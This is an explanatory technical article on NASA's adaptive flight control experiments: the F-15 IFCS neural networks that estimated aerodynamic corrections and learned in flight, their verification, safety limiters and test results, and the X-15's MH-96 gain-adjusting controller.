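Take a = 0.5, so that the error grows by itself, with b = 1 and r = 1. The gain is then 1.62, and the error shrinks at a rate of 1.12 per second. If damage halves the effect of the control surface, b falls to 0.5. With the old gain the error shrinks at only 0.31 per second. With the correct b, the equation gives a gain of 2.41 and a rate of 0.71. (The numbers are invented, and the F-15 used a version with matrices and discrete time steps.)

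The gains changed throughout the flight, but with a fixed network they depended, like scheduled gains, on measured conditions and a fixed calculation. The pilot could also choose among several sets of desired handling characteristics.

### The 1999 flights and the wrong nozzles

Engineers first sent the network's output only to the recording equipment. They then connected it to the new controller, so this fixed network influenced the control surfaces in flight. The pilot could quickly switch back to the conventional controller. NASA counts 15 flights, at 15,000 feet (Mach 0.6 to 0.9) and 35,000 feet (Mach 0.85 to 1.4).

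In roll, the aircraft followed the pilot's commands very closely. Pilots found its overall handling similar to or slightly better than with the conventional controller, but noticed that it handled less well in pitch. Davidson and colleagues list "level-one" handling among the results, meaning that the pilot needs no improvements. But Williams-Hayes later analysed a pitch manoeuvre flown with the same fixed network and predicted level-two handling, which means the aircraft is adequate but harder to fly.

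The engineers discovered the cause after the flights. They had trained the network on data for an F-15 with rectangular engine nozzles, but the aircraft now had round ones. The network had learned its data well enough, and an accurate table built from the same data would have contained the same error. Exposing the error required comparing the program with the aircraft rather than with its training data.

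When the project restarted in 2001, the team left the network unchanged because the wrong nozzle data let them test whether the learning part of the system could find and correct an error.

### Estimating and storing corrections

The learning part had two components. An identification algorithm estimated the true derivatives by comparing the movements of the control surfaces with the aircraft's response over the previous ten seconds, analysing the data by frequency. Each estimate then had to pass four tests before it was used. Two checked its error, the third checked that the aircraft had moved enough to provide information, and the fourth required good results over several successive calculations.

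The algorithm forgot anything older than ten seconds and produced poor estimates in steady flight. A second network, called a dynamic cell structure, therefore stored the difference between each valid estimate and the fixed network's value. It consisted of nodes, each representing a region of flight conditions, and of links between neighbouring nodes. When a new reading x arrived, the nearest node w moved towards it:

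w_new = w + η(x − w)

With η = 0.1, a node at Mach 0.80 would move to 0.81 after a reading at Mach 0.90. The network could also add nodes where its errors were large. When the aircraft returned to a familiar condition, the network could recall the stored difference even if the algorithm had no valid estimate at that moment. The controller would then use

corrected derivative = fixed network's value + learned difference

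Hageman and colleagues split the learning network into five smaller ones because a single large network trained slowly and let corrections in one axis disturb another. They call the design indirect adaptive control because learning affects the commands only by changing the controller's model of the aircraft.

In a piloted simulation, the team changed the aircraft's Cmα five seconds into the run, and its pitch rate no longer followed the pilot's commands well. They switched on learning at ten seconds, and the pilot moved the controls in pitch, roll and yaw specifically to give the algorithm data. In the last test, after 20 seconds, the aircraft followed its commands closely again, as intended. But after real damage, a pilot might not want to move the controls so much, or might not have ten seconds to spare.

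### What the system learned in flight

In early 2003 the team collected flight data and ran the learning software on it afterwards. During the first set of control movements, the algorithm produced no valid estimates because the flight condition was changing too fast for its ten-second window. It did better later in the flight. The learning network grew to 22 nodes and 70 links, but it could not learn the parts of the flight that had no valid estimates.

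Hageman and colleagues took the close match between the new estimates and the fixed network's values as a sign that the algorithm was working. This is weak evidence, because the fixed network contained a known error and supplied half of the derivatives the algorithm used.

The algorithm needed those values because the F-15 moved some of its surfaces together. The canards, for example, followed the angle of attack. Suppose they turned by half a degree for every degree of α, and the measured pitching moment changed by 0.006 per degree of α. The algorithm can observe only the total,

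Cmα + 0.5 × (canard derivative) = 0.006

If the fixed network gives 0.004 for the canards, the algorithm calculates Cmα as 0.004, but if the true canard value is 0.002, Cmα should be 0.005 (these numbers are also invented). The total is right as long as the canards follow α. If they jammed, the stored Cmα would be wrong until the algorithm had collected new data. The team accepted this weakness and estimated only 13 of the 26 derivatives in flight, taking the rest from the fixed network.

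That summer, the whole system ran on board. Williams-Hayes reports two 15-second automated manoeuvres at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, in which the computer moved the control surfaces at different frequencies so that the algorithm could distinguish their effects. In one of them, the first valid estimate of the tail's effect on pitch came after about four seconds. The average corrections were:

| Derivative | First manoeuvre | Second manoeuvre |
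|---|---|---|
| Pitching moment per degree of angle of attack | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| Pitching moment per degree of tail deflection | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| Vertical force per degree of angle of attack | 0.0017 | 0.0030 |
| Vertical force per degree of tail deflection | −0.0012 | −0.0006 |

The pitching moment corrections from the two manoeuvres agreed closely, but the vertical force corrections differed by roughly a factor of two. The correction to Cmα was more than half the size of the original value, and its positive sign means the aircraft was less stable in pitch than the fixed network's data implied. A wrong canard value would bias both manoeuvres in the same way, so their agreement does not prove that the correction was accurate. When NASA engineers compared the full and reduced versions of the algorithm at this flight condition, the estimates of Cmα differed until the engineers replaced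 the fixed network's values for the canards and pitch rate. Some of the correction may therefore have come from those values and not from the nozzles.

Moes, Smith and Morelli found that pitch estimates typically settled after about five seconds of control movements, but some roll and yaw estimates were less accurate because the signals were weak compared with the noise.

### Corrections that stayed in the recorder

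In these flights, the computer recorded the corrections and transmitted them to the ground but did not send them to the controller, which kept using the fixed network's uncorrected values. The NASA announcement carried by SpaceNews calls the identification algorithm "passive", although it also quotes the project manager on progress towards "learning, thinking, aircraft".

To estimate what the corrections would have achieved, Williams-Hayes put them into a simulation. Its response to pitch commands matched the flight recordings more closely than before, and the predicted handling improved from level two to level one. The predicted pilot rating improved by more than two points on the ten-point Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to grade handling. But a formula produced these ratings, and no pilot flew the real aircraft with the corrections active. The results also include no simulated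 damage, so they are much stronger evidence that the system can detect an error in its data than that it can save a damaged aircraft.

The design did include protection for later flights with the corrections active. The learning software ran on a separate, single-channel computer, and a safety monitor checked the derivatives before they reached the four-channel flight controller. The monitor scaled the derivatives to between 0 and 1, combined them in several groups to form checksums, and compared the checksums with stored limits. A large error, or a smaller one that persisted, would make the system revert to a safer mode. If the checksums were simple sums, two errors in opposite directions could cancel out and go undetected. The project's second-generation controller would give a learning network more direct influence over the aircraft.

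### Checking a fixed network before flight

Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) wrote *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, a guide to verifying the project's networks (checking the software against its specification) and validating them (checking that they do the job their users need). They considered a fixed network easier to verify because an engineer can calculate its expected output in advance and set an acceptable error.

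The sample specification limited the F-15 network's inputs to altitudes between 5,000 and 50,000 feet and Mach numbers between 0.2 and 1.6. The program replaced any value outside these limits with the nearest permitted one, so if the aircraft was flying at 2,000 feet, the network received an altitude of 5,000 feet. The specification did not cover the landing configuration. Each part of the network had only three to five inputs. Five inputs with 50 values each give 312.5 million combinations, which a computer could check in just over five minutes at a million per second.

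An engineer can cover the gaps between those points by calculating a limit on the network's slope. For one input and one layer of units, the network's output is y = Σvⱼtanh(wⱼx + bⱼ), plus a constant. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so the slope of y is at most Σ|vⱼwⱼ| in magnitude. If that sum is 0.0005 per degree and the test points are half a degree apart, the output at any point differs from its value at the nearest test point by at most 0.25 × 0.0005 = 0.000125. The same reasoning works for several inputs and layers, but the limits are looser.

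Mackall and colleagues used a less formal method. They recommended checking the slope for sudden changes and testing the network between its training points. In their sample data, one input has training points at 0, 2, 5 and 7.5 degrees, and test points halfway between them. The correct output at each test point is the average of the neighbouring training values. This tests whether the network behaves smoothly, but an error in the wind-tunnel data, such as the wrong nozzle shape, would appear in both the training and test data.

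The specification also permitted maximum errors of about 15 per cent of each derivative's range. If Cmα varied by 0.03 over all flight conditions, an error of 0.0045 would be acceptable, which is larger than the 0.0025 correction that the learning system found in 2003. A network that met its specification could therefore still be noticeably wrong. The guide describes the specification as one for an experimental aircraft, with only some of what the software class for crewed flight vehicles would require.

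### Why learning is harder to check

A network that learns has a different set of weights after each update:

new weights = old weights + learning gain × error

Its output therefore depends on its history as well as the current inputs. If a sensor could give only ten different readings, 40 updates in one second would allow 10⁴⁰ sequences. No test programme can cover them all, so engineers would need a mathematical proof that holds for every sequence, or a limit on what learning can change.

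Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues point out in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that a learning program gives the same results every time if its inputs and starting values are the same. The difficulty is proving that it will reach a good answer within seconds and remain stable while it learns. A learning method that always moves downhill on the error curve can stop in a shallow dip and never find the lowest point. Faster learning also increases the risk of instability.

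When good control keeps the aircraft flying smoothly, the controls hardly move, and an algorithm that keeps learning may start to fit sensor noise. The F-15's validity tests prevented this by rejecting estimates from these periods. Jacklin and colleagues warn that stopping and restarting learning, or adding control movements to help it, makes the system hard to verify analytically.

Mackall and colleagues left most of this to further research in their guide. For the dynamic cell structure, they suggested testing each software module, comparing different versions of the network and checking the boundaries between regions, where the output can change as a different node becomes the nearest. NASA researchers were still working on the wider question more than twenty years later. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues,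 2024) addressed what a certifier should ask for.

### Test tools and confidence measures

Some of the tools that Jacklin and colleagues describe search for failures before flight. The Automated Neural Flight Controller Test runs a simulation with many combinations of settings and grades each result. Another tool, RASCLE, needs fewer runs because it finds the direction in which stability falls fastest and follows it towards a failure. Both tools can find dangerous combinations but can't prove that none exist. Engineers can also extract if-then rules from a trained network to help them check it. This works for fixed networks, but the rules may soon be out of date if the network keeps learning.

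NASA Ames's Confidence Tool works during flight as well as before it. It treats the network's weights as uncertain and calculates how much that uncertainty could change the output. In a common approximation, the variance of the output is

gᵀΣg + s²

where g lists the output's sensitivity to each weight, Σ describes the uncertainty in the weights and s² is the variance of the measurement noise. If the network gives a correction of 0.0025 with a standard deviation of 0.0002, the true value probably lies between 0.0021 and 0.0029. With a standard deviation of 0.002, the range is −0.0015 to 0.0065, so even the sign is uncertain. The flight computer could then stop the network from learning or ignore its correction.

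Jacklin and colleagues suggest that a modified version of the tool could guarantee a maximum error for certification. The existing version could not show whether training had found the best solution or stopped at a poorer local minimum. It could also report high confidence in a network that closely matched the wrong data, as a network trained on data for the wrong engine nozzles might.

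## NASA's second F-15 experiment with a network that learned in flight

In 2006 NASA flew an F-15 whose control-surface commands depended partly on neural networks that were still learning. The aircraft was the NF-15B from the first experiment, but the new controller's networks responded directly to the gap between the motion the pilot commanded and the aircraft's actual motion, instead of estimating derivatives. They therefore needed no information about what had failed. The team tested them on two simulated failures, a loss of stability in pitch and a jammed tail surface. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, says the goal was to improve handling by one level, for example from level two to level one.

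### How the controller works

The controller starts from a reference model of how the aircraft should respond to the stick. In roll, the reference roll rate p follows

τ·dp/dt = K·s − p

where s is the stick's sideways position. If the pilot moves the stick and holds it, p approaches K·s and covers 63 per cent of the distance in τ seconds. The pitch model is a second-order formula, with one setting for how quickly the nose responds and another for how strongly the model damps overshoots. Engineers chose these values to give level-one handling.

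The next step, dynamic inversion, converts a desired acceleration into surface positions. The computer holds a simplified model of the aircraft, which for pitch alone would be

acceleration = m·q + n·δ

where q is the pitch rate and δ the tail deflection. Solving for δ gives the command:

δ = (desired acceleration − m·q) / n

Suppose m = −1 and n = 2. (These numbers and those in the learning example below are invented.) If the aircraft is pitching at 2 degrees per second and the desired acceleration is 6 degrees per second squared, the tail must move (6 + 2)/2 = 4 degrees. But if half the tail has jammed, n is really 1, and the same 4 degrees produce an acceleration of only −2 + 4 = 2 degrees per second squared.

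A proportional-integral-derivative loop corrects ordinary errors of this kind. It works like the proportional-integral loop in an engine controller, with a third term that responds to how fast the error is changing. The networks' job was to deal with errors too large for this loop. The acceleration that goes into the inversion is

reference acceleration + feedback correction − network output

Roll, pitch and yaw each had a network of a type called sigma-pi, which normally multiplies its inputs together in various combinations, weights each product and adds up the results. Perhinschi, Burken and colleagues, in *Performance Comparison of Different Neural Augmentation for the NASA Gen_2 IFCS F-15*, had compared three types of network for this controller. For the flights, the team left out the multiplication of inputs so that the networks would learn faster and be easier to analyse. Each output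 was then just a weighted sum:

U = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

The pitch network had seven inputs, including the commanded pitch acceleration, the pitch-rate error, the angle of attack and the roll command. The roll network had six inputs and the yaw network had ten. With one weight for each input, the system had 23 weights. At any instant, a network this simple acts as a set of extra gains, and an engineer can work out what each one does. The F-15 is therefore a useful test case, because its difficulties can't be explained by a network too large to understand.

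### One step of learning

The networks updated their weights 80 times a second. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give the learning rule, which for a single weight is

Δw = −G·(E·b + L·|E|·w)·Δt

Here E is a learning signal calculated from the tracking error and its running total, b is the weight's input and Δt is 0.0125 seconds. The adaptation gain G sets the speed of learning. The first term in the brackets changes the weight fastest when the error and the input are both large. The second, the error-modification term, pulls the weight back towards zero, and L sets the strength of that pull.

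Suppose the aircraft is pitching more slowly than the reference model, so that E = 3, and the commanded acceleration b is 4. With w = −0.1, G = 0.02 and L = 2,

Δw = −0.02 × (3 × 4 + 2 × 3 × (−0.1)) × 0.0125 = −0.02 × 11.4 × 0.0125 = −0.00285

The weight moves from −0.1 to −0.10285. Because the controller subtracts the network's output, a negative weight strengthens the command, and the network's addition grows from 0.4 to about 0.411. If E and b stayed the same, the weight would reach −0.5 in about two seconds and stop there, because the team had set that value as its limit. The network would then be increasing the command by half.

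The team also gave the inputs dead zones, ranges of error that the learning rule ignored. To set them, engineers flew an undamaged aircraft through moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, measured the errors and made the dead zones 20 per cent larger than those errors. The network would then learn little while the aircraft was undamaged.

*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues) cites a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights stay within bounds. Such a proof rules out errors that grow without limit, but the aircraft can still oscillate within the bounds.

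### The test with a less stable aircraft

The F-15's canards turned with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft stable in pitch. To simulate damage, the team multiplied this movement by a factor. At 1 the canards worked normally, at 0 they stayed still, and at −0.5 they moved half as far as usual in the opposite direction.

Two NASA pilots flew the test at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. In one task they held formation beside an F-18, and in the other they kept a gunsight on an F-18 in a 3g turn. They gave one Cooper-Harper rating for moving quickly to a new position and another for holding it precisely. Ratings of 1 to 3 count as level one, 4 to 6 as level two, and 7 to 9 as level three, at which the pilot can control the aircraft but can't do the task adequately. In this table, which shows the results for a multiplier of −0.5, the rating for quick moves comes first:

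| Pilot and task | No failure | Failure, networks off | Failure, networks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, formation | 2 and 2 | 2.5 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| B, formation | 2.5 and 1.5 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 2 |
| A, gunsight | 2 and 2 | 4 and 3 | 3 and 2 |
| B, gunsight, pitch | 2 and 1 | 3 and 2 | 2.5 and 1.5 |
| B, gunsight, sideways | 4.5 and 3 | 5 and 3 | 6 and 4 |

Pilot A's ratings returned to, or close to, those for the undamaged aircraft. Pilot B found it easier to hold formation precisely with the networks on, but harder to make quick moves. In the turn, the networks helped Pilot B slightly in pitch but made sideways control worse. Some ratings therefore showed the one-level improvement, while others fell by a level.

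Simulation had suggested a clearer benefit. *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft* (Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues, 2006) describes simulator tests with the same canard multiplier. The simulated aircraft overshot two or three times after each stick movement with the networks off, but followed the command closely by the third movement when they were on. The failure was milder in flight than the simulator had predicted, so the networks had less to correct.

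The team then made the failure more severe. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reports multipliers down to −1.75, at which the aircraft without learning was barely stable in pitch. An unstable aircraft needs a minimum amount of feedback, so the gain margin here is how far the gain can fall before the pilot loses control:

| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, networks off | Gain margin, networks on | Phase margin, networks off | Phase margin, networks on |
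|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 0.6 dB | Not flown | 12° | Not flown |

At −1.5, the gain could fall by about 18 per cent with the networks off and by about 44 per cent with them on. This is the programme's strongest evidence that learning in flight can help, because it comes from recordings of the aircraft's response, not a pilot's opinion. When Bosworth wrote, the pilots had not yet flown the formation and gunsight tasks with these larger failures.

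The margins also depend on treating the network's weights as constant. Engineers can calculate a stability margin only for a controller with constant gains, so Bosworth used each weight's average over the manoeuvre. The weights did not actually settle, especially after the larger failures. At −1.5 the pilot repeated a frequency sweep, moving the stick back and forth faster and faster. The weights kept changing, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely afterwards, but the higher gain had reduced the margin at high frequencies, and further increases in gain could have made the airframe vibrate.

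Pilots don't normally move the stick as fast as in the last part of a sweep, but Bosworth thought that gusts or a sudden manoeuvre to avoid a collision might have a similar effect. The learning rule did not measure stability margin, so the networks would not have responded to a lost margin until the aircraft started to oscillate. A certifier could not treat the figures in the table as properties of the design, because they apply to the network's weights at one time, and further manoeuvring would change those weights.

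### The test with a frozen tail surface

The F-15 pitches by moving the two halves of its horizontal tail, called stabilators, in the same direction, and rolls partly by moving them in opposite directions. With the left stabilator frozen, pulling the stick back produces only half the expected pitching moment and also rolls the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that fore-and-aft stick movements produced more roll than pitch. The team froze the left stabilator at its normal position for level flight, or at 2 or 4 degrees from it. In the 4-degree case, the right stabilator had to move another 3 degrees, and each aileron more than 5.5 degrees, to keep the aircraft level.

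The pilots gave these ratings for holding formation precisely:

| Frozen position | Pilot | Networks off | Networks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| Trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot B's two ratings of 7 followed pilot-induced oscillations in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and keep the movement going. Pilot A did not have this problem. With the surface 2 degrees from trim, Pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish with the networks on, and calculations with the recorded weights support this. The frequency at which the aircraft responded most strongly in pitch rose from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, and the unwanted roll fell by about 30 per cent.

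The gunsight results also varied. With the surface frozen at trim, Pilot A's rating for quick moves improved from 5 to 3. Pilot B's ratings for precise tracking with the surface at 2 degrees worsened from 2.5 to 6 in pitch and from 3 to 6 in roll. Bomben and colleagues concluded that the networks somewhat reduced the unwanted coupling between pitch and roll but made the aircraft much more prone to oscillation in pitch.

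The pilots also adapted to the failure, which complicates the comparison. On the first flight with the surface frozen at trim, Pilot A gave ratings of 6 for quick moves and 5 for precise tracking in formation. A fault in a control channel ended that flight before the team could switch on the networks. On a later flight, still without the networks, Pilot A rated the same failure 3 for both tasks. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes explain that the pilot had unconsciously begun moving the stick diagonally, which cancelled some of the roll.

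With the networks on, Pilot A also gave ratings of 3 and 3. Bomben and colleagues call this a marked improvement on the first flight and no change from the second. The second flight is the fairer baseline because the pilot had practised by then. The researchers suggest using guest pilots who would face the large failures without first practising on small ones.

### Why the aircraft oscillated in roll

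The aircraft responded to small stick movements in almost the same way at all three frozen positions once the controller had rebalanced it. Yet Pilot B had roll oscillations at two of them and none at the third. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes looked for an explanation in the weights the networks had learned. They put the recorded weights into a linear model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time.

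Most of the unusual roll response came from the weight that fed roll commands into the pitch network. At 2 degrees from trim, the network had set this weight to 0.33. Setting it to zero in the model made the roll response look normal, but the nose then moved more whenever the pilot rolled. Changing one of the roll network's weights from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 also restored the normal response, with no apparent drawback.

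In flight, the roll network had barely changed that weight, because formation flying is mainly a pitch task and the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation. The dead zone, which prevented needless learning on an undamaged aircraft, also kept the network from learning when damage made it necessary. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but might have made it too sensitive.

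Nearly identical failures gave different results, which is as troubling for a certifier as the oscillation. This suggests that the aircraft's handling depended on how the pilot had flown since the failure, as well as on the failure itself. A test with one pilot would not have been enough to rule out a roll oscillation, since Pilot A flew all three cases in formation without one.

Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues had not found this problem in their published simulation of a tail surface jammed at 4 degrees. Rolling the aircraft disturbed its vertical acceleration about 40 per cent less with the networks on than with them off. But the simulation used prepared stick movements, with no pilot reacting to the aircraft's motion, so a pilot-induced oscillation could not occur.

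Other predictions were more useful. The linear model of Bosworth and Williams-Hayes matched the flight recordings well for most responses, but less well for how sideways stick movements affected pitch. With the tail frozen at trim, one standard criterion predicted oscillations even without the networks, and both pilots reported some tendency to oscillate. Formulas for predicting pilots' ratings were too pessimistic. One gave 8.4 for that failure when applied to flight data, while the pilots' ratings ranged from 3 to 6. This is a reason for caution about the ratings in the first F-15 experiment, which also came from a formula.

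### The redesigned networks

Burken and colleagues traced many of these problems to the choice of inputs. The commanded acceleration, which the pitch and roll networks used as an input, included the feedback correction. Both this correction and the learning signal came from the same tracking error e. In the simplest case, b = c₁e and E = c₂e, and the main part of the learning rule becomes

Δw = −G·c₁c₂·e²·Δt

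Since e² is never negative, the weight always moves in the same direction. If the aircraft swings equally far above and below its reference, the average error is zero, but the weight keeps growing and so does the gain.

Delayed signals between the network's computer and the flight computer made this worse. They arrived four or five steps late, about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, so a quick stick movement produced errors that no correction could remove. These errors increased the weight, which led to oscillations that caused more errors. The oscillations could continue even after the pilot had stopped moving the stick.

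The separate dead zones for each input were another weakness. In roll, one dead zone blocked almost all the learning signal while another let nearly all of it through, so the weights in the same network did not adjust together. The team made five changes:

| Change | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Remove the feedback correction from the inputs | Stop weights from growing in one direction |
| Use one dead zone for each axis | Let the weights in a network learn together |
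| Train the yaw network on errors in sideslip angle | Reduce sideways motion after a tail failure |
| Slow down learning during large inputs | Avoid sudden changes in the weights |
| Make the weights decay | Let unneeded weights fade |

To slow learning, the controller replaced the gain G with G/(1 + R·b²), written here for one input, where R is a constant. With R = 0.1, an input of 2 slows learning to 71 per cent of its original speed, and an input of 10 slows it to 9 per cent. To make the weights decay, the controller multiplied each old weight by a number slightly below 1 at every step. If that number were 0.999, a weight with no further learning would halve in about nine seconds. Decay can also erase a correction that the aircraft still needs.

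The team then compared the conventional feedback without networks, the original networks and the redesigned ones in flight, with the left stabilator frozen at trim. Pilots banked the aircraft from one side to the other and also flew formation:

| Result | No networks | Original networks | Redesigned networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest roll-rate error while banking | About 14° per second | About the same or worse | 7° per second |
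| Average rating for precise formation flying | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Burken and colleagues also compared the average and spread of the errors in roll and pitch, because pilots can't repeat a stick movement exactly. The redesigned networks did best in both axes. Burken and colleagues acknowledge that a firm conclusion about the ratings would need more data. Practice may also have improved the redesigned version's ratings, since the pilots flew it only after many flights with a frozen tail. The halved roll error is stronger evidence, although practice might have reduced that error too.

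Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, fed the simulator the stick and pedal movements recorded on a flight with the redesigned networks, and found that it closely reproduced the flight. Four of the yaw network's weights still grew throughout a simulator test with no failure, but they stayed small and had little effect.

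### Lessons about tuning

Bomben and colleagues reported that the original controller had needed significant tuning, much of it in a piloted simulator, before it worked throughout its flight range. They recognised that this contradicted the promise that it could handle unforeseen failures. If engineers have to tune a controller until it copes with a jammed left stabilator, its success with that failure is weak evidence that it would cope with a missing wingtip.

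Much of the work also had little to do with learning. An early version of the controller had high feedback gains and handled simulated failures with almost no help from the networks. Those gains could have set off vibrations in the airframe, so engineers lowered them, and the controller then needed much more help from the networks. The dynamic inversion also made the coupling between axes worse, because it used a model of the undamaged aircraft. Engineers replaced it in yaw with a conventional loop. Bomben and colleagues noted that a simpler conventional controller would not have added this coupling.

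The pilots adapted to the coupling better than the team had expected. Bomben and colleagues therefore suggested that preventing oscillations might matter more than removing every unwanted roll when bringing a damaged aircraft home. They also recommended better models of how unusual combinations of surface positions affect an aircraft. Bosworth wanted future learning rules to take the stability margin into account directly.

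### How NASA limited the risk

NASA could fly networks with these weaknesses because it had limited what they could do. As in the first experiment, the learning software ran on a single-channel computer, so the team worried most that a fault would suddenly drive a control surface to an extreme position and hold it there. The pilots would accept a disturbance of no more than 2g vertically and 0.5g sideways if the system disengaged.

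The first protection was a monitor that switched the aircraft back to its conventional controller if the aircraft left a permitted range. The range covered altitudes of 15,000 to 35,000 feet, Mach numbers of 0.55 to 0.95 and angles of attack of −4 to 12 degrees, along with limits on rotation rates and acceleration. The monitor was too slow by itself. When engineers simulated a runaway pitch command, it disengaged the networks at 6g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5g. In a similar roll test, the aircraft never reached the monitor's limit, so the networks stayed engaged.

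The team therefore added a "floating limiter", a window that follows the network's command at a restricted speed. Inside the window, the command can change at any speed. If it reaches the edge, it can move only as fast as the window does, and the network stops learning. If it stays there too long, the conventional controller takes over. Shortly after a stabilator froze at trim, for example, the pitch window could move by 50 degrees per second squared in each second. The limiter allowed a command to stay at the edge for only a tenth of a second, so a runaway command could jump to the edge at once but then gain only another 5 degrees per second squared before the system disengaged. In the simulated runaway pitch test, this reduced the peak from 10.5g to about 2.3g.

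To check the loads on the airframe, engineers simulated a runaway command at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. If the load in any run exceeded 80 per cent of the design load, the team did not fly that test unless further analysis showed that the prepared stick movements had contributed to the load and that a real pilot's inputs would keep it within the limit. In one case without the floating limiter, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 per cent of the design load.

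The pilots and the control room provided further protection. Turning on the networks and a simulated failure could take as many as 14 actions in the cockpit, and the control room had to approve each selection and check it afterwards. The team began with mild failures and gradually made them more severe. The pilots could also disengage the system in three ways.

### What an airliner could not rely on

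An airliner could have limits on a network's commands, a run-time monitor and automatic reversion to a conventional controller. But it could not rely on people in a control room watching the weights, or on a crew who knew in advance what was about to fail. It also could not restrict the system to altitudes above 15,000 feet, because a damaged airliner has to descend and land. The F-15 team did not test learning during a landing with either failure.

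Reverting to the conventional controller would also be much less useful on an airliner with a real jammed surface. Software had created the failure on the F-15, so disengaging the research system gave the pilot an undamaged aircraft again. The airliner would still be damaged after the conventional controller took over. That controller would protect the passengers from a faulty network only if it could also cope with the damage, and in that case the airline might not need the network.

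The floating limiter depended on the simulated failures as well. Larson and colleagues gave it different settings for each type and size of failure, which was possible because they had chosen the failure beforehand. In simulations of the largest failures, it sometimes disengaged the networks within a few steps after they were switched on. Although the networks needed no information about what had failed, the limiter that made them safe to fly did, so an airliner's crew or computer would have to diagnose the damage before choosing the right settings.

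## Adaptive flight control without neural networks on the X-15 and F/A-18

NASA flew an adaptive controller without a neural network on the X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s, and around 2010 it tested three deliberately simple ones on an F/A-18 fighter. Both aircraft had oscillations like those of the F-15 whose networks learned in flight, so adaptive controllers can have this problem even without a neural network.

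### How the X-15's controller set its gain

The X-15 dropped from a bomber, climbed above most of the atmosphere and glided back. In a flight of about 12 minutes, dynamic pressure ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot, so the effect of the control surfaces changed greatly. Two of the three aircraft had conventional controllers with fixed gains. The third had the MH-96, a controller from Minneapolis Honeywell that adjusted its gains without measuring speed or altitude. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller first flew in December 1961 and made 65 flights.

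The pilot's stick set a desired rotation rate, which a reference model smoothed with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller multiplied the difference between this rate and the measured one by a gain, and moved the surfaces accordingly. A high gain keeps the aircraft close to the model, but above a critical value the aircraft oscillates. The critical gain falls as the surfaces become more effective. If oscillation begins when gain times effectiveness reaches 10, for example, the gain can be 5 where effectiveness is 2, but only 0.5 where it is 20. (These numbers are invented.)

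The MH-96 found the critical gain by approaching it. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the calculation. A filter picked out the part of the controller's output δ near the frequency at which oscillation would begin, and the gain computer calculated

y = |filtered δ| − k

where k was the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain rose while y was negative and fell when y was positive, so a small oscillation was part of normal operation. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the aim as a gain margin of nearly zero. A certifier who asked for the 6-decibel margin of Csank and colleagues' engine loop would have had to reject the MH-96's basic method.

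The high gain was most useful during re-entry. In thin air it damped the aircraft's oscillations before deceleration built up, whereas the fixed-gain aircraft were usually still oscillating at that point. In denser air, pilots rated the two systems about the same. Thompson and Welsh concluded that adaptive control had not substantially improved handling, even on an aircraft with the X-15's range of speed and altitude. In a simulator, however, the MH-96 kept the aircraft flyable after changes to its stability that made it uncontrollable without assistance.

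### Signals that misled the gain computer

The gain computer couldn't distinguish the oscillation it was meant to detect from other signals at the same frequency, so turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements could lower the gain unnecessarily. This was usually harmless, because fixed-gain channels worked alongside the adaptive ones and kept the total gain above a minimum.

A large, slow command could have the opposite effect, because it saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, so the gain rose past its critical value. The surfaces could move at only 26 degrees per second. When commands exceeded that speed, the surfaces lagged, and the delay kept the oscillation going in what engineers call a limit cycle. The X-15 also used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so an oscillation in pitch could leave no movement available for roll. NASA reports that the aircraft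 was briefly uncontrollable in roll for this reason on two flights.

Slack in the mechanical linkages could also keep a small oscillation from moving the surfaces at all. During re-entry, the gain could therefore stay at its maximum after the air had become too dense for a gain that high.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was due to fly the third X-15 to about 250,000 feet and carry out several experiments. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence:

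| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 00 s | An experiment's motor begins arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports warning lights for the flight-data computer and instruments |
| 1 min 33 s | He starts a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, and the nose begins to drift right |
| 2 min 21 s | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2 min 44 s | The aircraft passes its highest point, above 260,000 feet |
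| 2 min 58 s | He takes direct control of the steering jets |
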